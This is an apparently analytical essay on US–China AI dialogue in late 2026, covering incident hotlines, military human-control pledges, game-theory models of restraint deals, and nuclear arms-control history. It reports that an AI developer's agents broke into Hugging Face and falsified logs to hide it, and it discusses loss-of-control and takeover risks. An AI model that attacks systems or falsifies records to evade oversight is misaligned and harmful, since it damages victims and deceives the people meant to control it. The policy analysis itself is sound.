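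The two governments agreed to talk but disagreed about whether anyone else should help set the rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Xi wants common international rules and had launched a new organisation for AI cooperation in July.

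### The name "Super Intelligence"

Trump now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence". The term covers the chatbots and programming tools people already use, so it is much broader than superintelligence in the usual sense. He used the name at the United Nations in September. After meeting Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, and he considered it far more accurate than "artificial intelligence".

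According to Mint, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The spokesperson added that AI technologies were continuously developing and that all parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus. This suggests that Beijing believed the two sides had not yet agreed on the name. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of what Xi liked, and it continued to write "AI".

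Chinese media handled the term the same way. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV put the Chinese phrase for "super intelligence", 超级智能, in quotation marks when it reported that Bessent would discuss the subject in Shenzhen. In the same sentence, it switched to its own terms, writing that he hoped to exchange standards for testing "large models" and to manage "AI risks".

English-language reports have been less careful with the American term, which is not evidence that either government believes superintelligence is coming. Trump applies it to existing products, though his choice of words may reflect how impressive he finds AI. Reuters and others sometimes write the term as one word, "superintelligence", which makes Bessent appear to have announced talks with China about machines far more capable than people. Searching official statements for the word would also suggest that the US suddenly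 became interested in superintelligence in September 2026 and that China agreed to share that interest.

### What a warning would require

Neither government defined an "incident". The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November officials had still not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

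The July attack on Hugging Face shows why these details matter. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, a warning would have required several steps:

1. OpenAI would have to discover that its agents were responsible and tell the US government.
2. Officials would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report to China.
3. They would need to reach someone in Beijing who could understand the technical details and had access to senior leaders.
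4. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks such a break-in is a likely trigger for a notification. He told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Technical staff would probably have to work on this full-time. In the United States, the September accord with six AI companies is voluntary, so the government would depend at least partly on the companies' goodwill for information.

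Even a cooperative company may not know at first what has happened. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. A channel between governments could not have carried a useful explanation before then, when the victim would have been trying to work out who was attacking it.

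The last step, assuring the other government that such an incident was not a deliberate attack, may be the hardest. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a hotline would be progress, because it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would currently give that assurance. But a government that had ordered an attack could also use the hotline to call it an accident. Logs might help to show what happened, but OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information, and the records that would best prove an accident might also reveal how a company trains and tests its most advanced models.

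Kyle Chan expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by AI that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

### Bessent's speech

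In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

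The proposal on testing went further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. It also fits Bessent's campaign at home for more scrutiny of new models, which Trump had resisted. The speech is therefore better evidence of Bessent's expectations than of Trump's.

Bessent did not think cooperation would end the rivalry, and he said the United States should "harbor no illusions" about its differences with China. Days later, the Commerce Department issued the rule on rented chips that Bessent's Treasury had helped to write. The senior American official most committed to the dialogue was therefore also trying to limit China's computing power. The two policies are compatible if he believes AI is dangerous and the leading country will have a large advantage.

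### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, but the leaders had trade, farm sales, Iran and Taiwan to discuss as well as AI. They could hardly have negotiated rules for AI themselves in that hour.

Xi's published remarks on AI amount to one sentence. He said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), which relies on Xinhua. He had said much the same in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September. The Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account mentions no specific safety mechanism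 (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Trump had more to say about AI, and his statements over two days are hard to fit together:

- At the APEC summit on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and added that people had to be careful.
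- He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".
- At the White House on 20 November, he said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had therefore agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He also told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins."

The first two statements are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but not to rules he makes with Xi. Kratsios had made a similar distinction in September. The third combines a fear that AI could become too powerful with a belief that the side with the most powerful AI will win, and that belief makes it hard to accept any guardrail that slows one's own side.

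The promise of guardrails was a change from September, when Trump wanted to leave AI as it was. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. The Chinese account does not mention joint guardrails, so Xi may have only repeated his usual line on human control, and Trump may have described that as an agreement.

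Trump also had domestic reasons to sound more cautious. According to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, growing technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unchecked growth in data centres. Another explanation, from Chan, is that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. On Chan's account, Trump's support for the dialogue could fade if Chinese models caught up.

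### Humans and military decisions

Bessent announced a more specific result on 20 November, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, carried by The Straits Times.

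VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was missing from every written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account includes only the general sentence about human control and sets no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so he may well have accepted a broader version, but the only evidence so far is what one American official said on television.

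Its practical meaning is also unclear. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, a swarm of drones could choose its own targets for hours after an officer authorised the mission. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

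Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser interpretation. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

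Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" over AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead". He called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best defence against them was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. This position leaves little room for an agreement to slow AI development.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

The two governments had promised another exchange by November, but it is unclear whether it happened. They probably counted the New York talks of 20 September as the first, since both texts refer to the "next" exchange. UDN describes those talks as a completed first round, chaired by He Lifeng and Bessent. Yet on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible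 department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

UDN later reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and that officials were preparing it through the existing trade-talk channels. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should cover, and an accompanying caption still described the exchange as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced that the round took place or who attended. Officials may have met privately, or treated the conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent was there with Trump.

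Using trade negotiators has advantages, since Bessent and He already know each other and have direct access to their leaders. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too, and neither man is an expert on how AI systems fail. The governments could take a first practical step towards the kind of channel Triolo describes by naming technical staff.

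Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, as host, had already asked the G20 to stay out of AI governance, so any new AI commitment there was more likely to come from a private meeting between the two leaders than from the summit as a whole.

At their three-way meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association as wanting "much more than rhetoric". The leaders did not agree to limit nuclear weapons even though they have no doubt that these are dangerous, so their failure to limit AI doesn't by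 itself show that they doubt its dangers.

### What the analysts think is possible

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this competition complicates any cooperation, though talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

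Chan considers "a grand bargain, or some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of CSET would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Abiri's commentary proposes that the countries next discuss a more demanding topic, which is what developers must do before they release a system.

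These estimates are consistent because Sisson and Bresnick describe first steps, while McGuire and Chan describe the upper limit. A rule on what developers must do before release would be close to that limit. Each government could apply it to its own companies without handing secrets to the other, but unlike a conversation or a warning, the rule could delay a product.

### Agreement without restraint

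By the end of November the two governments had agreed in writing to exchange views and to set up a channel for warnings. American statements were the only evidence for the military understanding and the joint guardrails. None of the announced results would stop a laboratory in either country from training a larger model, automating its research or releasing an untested system.

The meetings are evidence that the leaders' views of AI's dangers had moved closer together, mainly because Trump's had changed. Xi repeated his pre-summit position on human control. Trump went from ruling out guardrails to promising some within two months. But both men could have accepted everything proposed because they feared cyberattacks and accidents with existing AI agents, so the meetings provide little evidence about whether they fear losing control of a system more capable than people.

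Trump's remark that whoever wins "SI" wins expresses as strong a view of AI's power as any that Biden's advisers held. The Chinese accounts contain no similar statement, although in September China's state security minister had called AI the main battleground with the United States. Neither government mentioned when AGI might arrive or how it might be built, and people who disagree about both can take part in the dialogue. This makes the talks easier to continue, but it also means an official in Beijing who expects AGI in three years and one who expects it in thirty could approve the same text.

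## What converging expectations imply for agreements to restrain frontier AI

An agreement to restrain frontier AI would require much more of the two governments than a dialogue does. It might cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid AI systems from designing their successors, and both countries would have to give something up under either rule. Some people think China would accept such limits more readily while it remains unconvinced about AGI, but others think it would have no reason to accept them until it is convinced.

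### The two claims

The first view starts from Dean Ball's relief that Beijing seemed unconvinced about AGI. Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's Action Plan, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a country that comes late to a technology must do more to catch up. He feared what China might do if it changed its mind late and was far behind. According to Qian, others who shared his relief thought China's lack of interest gave the United States time to extend its lead or gave safety research time to catch up.

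The claim about agreements goes further than Ball did. If Beijing cares little about AGI, it gives up little by accepting a limit on it and has no strong reason to cheat. Convergence would then remove an opportunity for agreement, because a China that wanted AGI would be reluctant to give it up. Ball was talking about conflict, and he favoured negotiation. In the same interview, he supported talks between the governments about what their models can do and how to test them. He also agreed with the host that a treaty against building superintelligence prematurely would suit both sides, at least if both saw a problem to deal with.

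That condition supports the opposite claim, that a state won't limit something it doesn't take seriously. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, summarises an interview in which Helen Toner of CSET doubted that the groundwork for productive talks existed, because the two governments agreed on very little about what AGI is, whether it might come soon and whether it is dangerous. "Without shared understanding of the problem, negotiating solutions is very difficult," he writes. Toner also said that China knows the Americans want talks more than it does, so it can suspend them to show displeasure. A Chinese government that feared AGI would have more to lose by using that tactic. On this view, convergence creates an opportunity for agreement.

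Both claims treat being convinced about AGI as a single belief, although a government's views of its arrival, power and danger can change separately.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up and describe no real government's estimates. The United States and China are considering a deal under which neither builds AGI, and each gives that outcome a value of 0. Without a deal, both race. Each government works out what racing is worth to it:

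value of racing = b + p × [(1 − d)(100q − 100(1 − q)) − 500d]

- p is the chance that AGI arrives during the period the deal would cover.
- q is the government's estimate of its own chance of building AGI first. Winning is worth 100 points and losing costs 100.
- d is the chance that AGI, once somebody builds it, causes a catastrophe that costs each country 500 points.
- b is the ordinary benefit of unrestricted AI, such as better software and medicines, which the deal would give up. It is worth 5 points whether or not AGI arrives.

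A government wants the deal if racing is worth less than 0. Suppose China thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving and that, if it does, China has a 20% chance of winning and there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, the contest is worth −60 to China (20 − 80). Multiplying by 0.95 gives −57, and subtracting 25 for the risk of catastrophe gives −82. Because China thinks AGI has only a 5% chance of arriving, it counts this as a loss of 4.1. Adding the ordinary benefit of 5 makes racing worth 0.9, so China does not want the deal.

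| Government | Chance of AGI (p) | Chance of winning (q) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Value of racing | Response to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.9 | Narrowly refuses |
| China | 50% | 20% | 5% | −36 | Accepts |
| United States | 50% | 80% | 5% | 21 | Refuses |
| United States | 50% | 80% | 20% | −21 | Accepts |

China's change of mind in the first two rows supports the second claim. It still considers AGI just as dangerous and its own chances just as poor, but it now expects a contest that it will probably lose, so it wants to call it off. It would accept an agreement as soon as p rose above about 6%.

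The United States also expects AGI in this example, but it refuses the agreement because it expects to win. It would accept only if it put the chance of catastrophe, d, above 12.5%. Fear of catastrophe isn't enough by itself, though. If the United States gave AGI only a 5% chance of arriving, racing would still be worth 2.4 points to it with d at 20%, so it would take the risk to keep its 5 points of ordinary benefit.

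The first claim looks stronger once both governments have signed. If China secretly builds AGI while the United States complies, China is sure to win, so q is 1. Cheating gains China 8.5 points if it thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving, and 40 points if it thinks the chance is 50%. Believing that AGI is likely therefore makes China more eager to sign the deal, but also much more tempted to break it. If China also puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, however, cheating leaves it 5 points worse off, because it gains nothing from winning if it loses control of the AGI it has built.

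A government that believes AGI is coming has more at stake in an agreement to restrain it, and is more tempted to cheat. But whether it wants an agreement depends more on how dangerous it thinks AGI is and who it thinks will win the race to build it. So even if we had evidence that Beijing and Washington now expect AGI at similar dates, we could not infer from it whether they were closer to an agreement.

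The model allows only one deal, a complete ban, while real negotiators could choose a limit on training or a rule about testing. It treats each government as one person, and it treats the beliefs as independent, although an official who reads that AGI is near will often read in the same article that it is dangerous. It also keeps d the same for a country that cheats alone, although that country could work more slowly and carefully than one with a rival close behind. That would make cheating more attractive than it is in the model. The model also omits other things a government might do instead of racing or signing, such as sabotaging the other side's data centres, which is closer to what worried Ball.

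### When each side would stop if the other did

Researchers who take a more formal approach to the race disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement would therefore need some way to punish or prevent cheating. In a trust dilemma, each country would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too, so convincing reassurance might be enough.

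*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) disagree in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the assumptions that might make the United States race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, also make racing extremely dangerous. A rival facing such an advantage might go to war to prevent it, and a hurried developer might lose control. In the invented example, where China expects AGI, changing only its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20% turns its prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

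Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a moratorium on superintelligence served each state's own interests. In their preprint, a state either pauses or races. Racing makes it faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control. They measure the cost of that disaster against the benefit of a safe victory, which they set at 1. For two evenly matched states that see the contest as winner-takes-all, and in which luck plays a small part, their formulas give these results:

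- If the disaster would cost less than about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other is racing.

The two thresholds depend on the benefits of winning as well as the danger. They fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser can expect to keep 30% of the benefits of superintelligence. A government that believes technology spreads quickly, as many in China seem to, should therefore find a moratorium easier to accept.

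When one state is well ahead, with an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike, the formulas imply that it would join a mutual pause even if losing control would do it no harm. The weaker state would join only if the harm to it from losing control were at least 3.6. In the invented example, however, the leader refused. The results differ because the two models define stopping differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is a period of maximum caution, after which somebody still builds superintelligence and the leader is still the favourite to win, whereas in the example nobody builds it. If the United States proposed the first kind of pause, it would sacrifice little and China would remain in the same position. China's foreign ministry suspected roughly this when it dismissed September's calls for a slowdown.

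Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages states to race. That conclusion would support the claim that convergence ends an opportunity for agreement, but their formulas don't quite show it. Someone always wins in their model, so they vary how much luck decides the winner. They find that states race more when a small lead is enough to win. This is little evidence of how a state would act if it doubted that superintelligence will ever exist.

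Some researchers think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, and the new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence concerns Western countries, and Trump has revoked the Biden order they cite. They also mention that China signed the Bletchley declaration, and *Qiushi*'s recent warning about human survival would support their argument better than more American polling.

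Danger can also make agreement possible in other models. Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, accounts for risks that accumulate as AI develops, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement, if each side values victory about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power and a side that breaks the agreement first has at most a 75% chance of winning.

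Negotiators can influence the second condition. An agreement is more stable if whoever breaks it gains only a small head start. If a rule stopped both countries from training larger models but let them keep huge clusters of idle chips, either country could easily gain by breaking it. If they also had to put the chips under shared monitoring, each would have more warning if the other withdrew.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

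After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both fully believed in the power of nuclear technology but still failed to agree to control it. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect all countries. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

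Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, then settle how to control atomic energy. At the end of December, the commission approved a report supporting the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet agreement and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

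Shared belief in a technology's power is not enough to produce an agreement to restrain it. In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union doubted that atomic bombs worked or that they gave their owner great power, yet the two did not agree on controls. Stalin had begun a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes him as seeing the bomb above all as a blow to the balance of power, which he meant to restore by getting a bomb of his own. The American plan for control would have made his scientists stop while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge.

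American expectations of a long lead also made it easier to insist on demanding terms. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, while many scientists thought it would need less than five. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate thought they could wait, so they had little reason to compromise on inspection or the veto.

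The 1946 case counts against the simple claim that converging expectations create an opportunity for agreement, although belief in the bomb wasn't the only obstacle. The two governments also distrusted each other deeply, and Stalin would have had to admit foreign inspectors to a closed country. The case is also an imperfect test of fears about AI. People feared that governments would use the bomb, whereas some people fear that AI would act against its makers' wishes. Because that danger would also threaten the country that won the race, even a government confident of winning would have a reason to stop, which neither Washington nor Moscow quite had in 1946.

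### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

The second case ended in an agreement, although the Soviet government had earlier rejected the argument for it. In June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade Kosygin that both countries should limit their defences against missiles. McNamara reasoned that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and both would spend more without being safer. Kosygin was indignant. The Soviet Union was building a defensive system around Moscow, and he saw nothing wrong with a country protecting its own people.

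Five years later, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country only two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

In a 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler attributed the change to the spread of an idea. American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control in the 1950s and early 1960s and first persuaded their own government. They then made the case to Soviet scientists, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, and some of those scientists had access to Soviet leaders. On Adler's account, the treaty became possible because the two governments came to share a view of what made nuclear war more likely.

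Other motives could also explain why the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By about 1970 it had roughly as many land-based missiles as the United States, so it could negotiate as an equal without accepting permanent inferiority. Its missile defense system around Moscow was expensive and of doubtful use, and Soviet officials expected the one the Americans were starting to build to be better, so a treaty would stop a competition the Soviet Union might lose. Moscow also had reason to seek calmer relations with Washington after fighting on the border with China in 1969. The historian Richard Pipes argued in 1977 that Soviet military doctrine still aimed at fighting and winning a nuclear war, which suggests that Soviet leaders could have signed the treaty without adopting the American theory behind it.

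These explanations can all be partly true. Scientists may have given Soviet officials a respectable argument for a policy that had become convenient for other reasons. This matters for AI because both governments believed throughout that nuclear missiles worked, and the beliefs that changed between 1967 and 1972 were about danger and about who would come out ahead.

The treaty limiting missile defences was also much easier to keep than a limit on frontier AI would be. Missile defences needed large radars and launch sites that took years to build and that satellites could see, so a country that cheated would have been caught long before its defences worked. Satellites can find a large data centre too, but they can't show what its chips are computing or whether researchers have found a way to train a better model with fewer chips. Missile defence also had no commercial customers, whereas a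 limit on AI would take products away from companies and voters. In late 2026, much of American business investment depended on those products continuing to improve.

### Whether the first superintelligence would be decisive

Much of the American case against restraint depends on a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology large enough for its owner to dominate everyone else. The invented example assumes a weaker version of this idea by scoring victory at 100 points and defeat at −100. If the scores are only 20 and −20, because the loser can soon catch up, the United States accepts the deal even when the chance of catastrophe is 5%, since racing is then worth −1.8 points to it. For a China that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, the gain from cheating falls from 40 points to 2.

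Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between American and Chinese AI laboratories is real. He described Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as believing that it would be "all over" if the United States lost, because a superintelligent China could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and make the country permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give either country such an advantage, and in his experience nuclear security specialists find Bessent's scenario very hard to accept.

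Their doubts matter because nuclear weapons are the main reason one great power can't dictate to another. Rendall and colleagues review how AI might change that. It might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile shield that nothing gets through. James Fearon, one of the sceptics they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. But Rendall and colleagues add that the idea that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent could be dangerous even if it is wrong, because a government that feared losing its deterrent could become quicker to fire in a crisis.

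In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether one country could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate its rival. They imagine AI progress as a long series of levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. A large lead would also be hard to protect. People generally rate AI companies' computer security at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only a 5 would keep out a determined state, so a rival could steal the leading model and build on it. The rival might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

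*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, a Washington AI policy think tank, takes a similar view, pointing out that China would not lose its independence merely because the United States built superintelligence a week earlier. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between the two countries' systems, which makes the current lag of several months hard to interpret. At AI's recent pace of improvement, several months is probably not enough to dominate a nuclear power, but if AI research becomes fully automated and speeds up enormously, the same lag might amount to many levels of capability.

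Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own systems, and that it would be most likely to lose control of them during a very rapid cycle of self-improvement. This is a good argument against expecting a neat victory, but it won't reassure a rival. A Chinese official could believe that an American attempt at domination would probably end in disaster for everyone and still feel obliged to prevent the attempt.

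Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes electricity, factories and getting companies to use the technology. He rejects the idea of a race with a finishing line. A government that agrees would see AI as an economic competition that no single invention will settle. It would therefore have less reason to fear a rival's breakthrough or to sign a treaty about one.

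### Arguments for racing and against it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the case for an American race to AGI rests on three assumptions as well as that of a decisive advantage: that AGI is feasible soon, that American security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will. Supporters of a race add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by studying it, so slowing development would also slow safety research. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a version of the case that puts speed before everything else because the leading country's values will spread around the world.

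These are serious arguments, and the one about safety research has been partly right so far. Researchers could hardly have studied how swarms of agents deceive their operators before such agents existed. But the knowledge is useful only if someone can act on it. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a company under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from learning that it should. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

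*Against racing to AGI* also lists dangers other than losing control of the technology: deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that societies can't absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that all work as intended. Better alignment would not by itself solve any of these. Rendall and colleagues argue that at most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States.

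Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument with scores for how each country fares.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, because a country whose rival holds back does equally well whether it races or not. But if the rival races, the country still does better by racing too. Racing is therefore never the worse choice in that table, and a cautious defence ministry could still choose it based on these scores.

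The two philosophers reply that no rival is certain to race, and they don't claim to have shown what a country should do if one were. In 2025 they thought no race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and laboratories were giving away many of their best models. An American sprint might persuade China to start racing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they wanted Washington to avoid provoking it.

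This turns a version of Ball's relief into a policy. If Beijing is unconvinced, the United States has room to be careful, and it should avoid speeches and crash programmes that might change Chinese minds. The policy's weakness is that American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars and publicly predicting self-improving AI, and Chinese officials can read those predictions whatever the White House says.

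An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, opposes a deal on the grounds that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, and it compares this with German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet nuclear arms control. The two legal systems do differ, but the claim about Beijing's intentions needs evidence from Beijing, which the historical comparisons can't supply. Negotiators would want to be able to detect cheating even if they trusted China more. In the invented example, even an honest government that expects AGI has a motive to cheat.

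Some analysts would give up on conventional treaties. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. Washington could start on this strategy without Beijing's agreement, but the strategy would do much less about a system that escaped its own developer.

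In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using threats to deter countries from building superintelligence. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each country would sabotage any rival project that came close, so neither would try. *Against racing to AGI* points out that this works only if the important decision-makers already believe that their rivals consider superintelligence either extremely dangerous or decisive. A Chinese government that seemed indifferent to AGI would not deter an American laboratory. This kind of deterrence therefore requires the two countries to converge on the belief that superintelligence would bring power, which is the belief that makes a voluntary agreement hardest.

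### China's nearness to the lead

Chris McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. He has experience negotiating agreements to restrain technology. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he said he worked on nuclear arms control with Russia before he handled technology policy towards China in the Biden White House.

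The invented example shows what he might mean. China accepted the deal because it gave itself only a 20% chance of winning. If it were just as confident that AGI was coming but gave itself a 60% chance, racing would be worth 2 points and it would refuse. The Americans could still believe they had an 80% chance. These estimates add up to 140%, so at least one must be wrong, but either government could still turn down a deal based on its own estimate.

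The United States and China are both quite likely to be optimistic about their own position in AI. In a clip that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Bessent called the United States "an AI superpower" and China "second". Chinese companies keep announcing that they have matched the latest American model in some respect. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI systems are much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what they can do are imprecise. Each side can therefore find figures that favour it.

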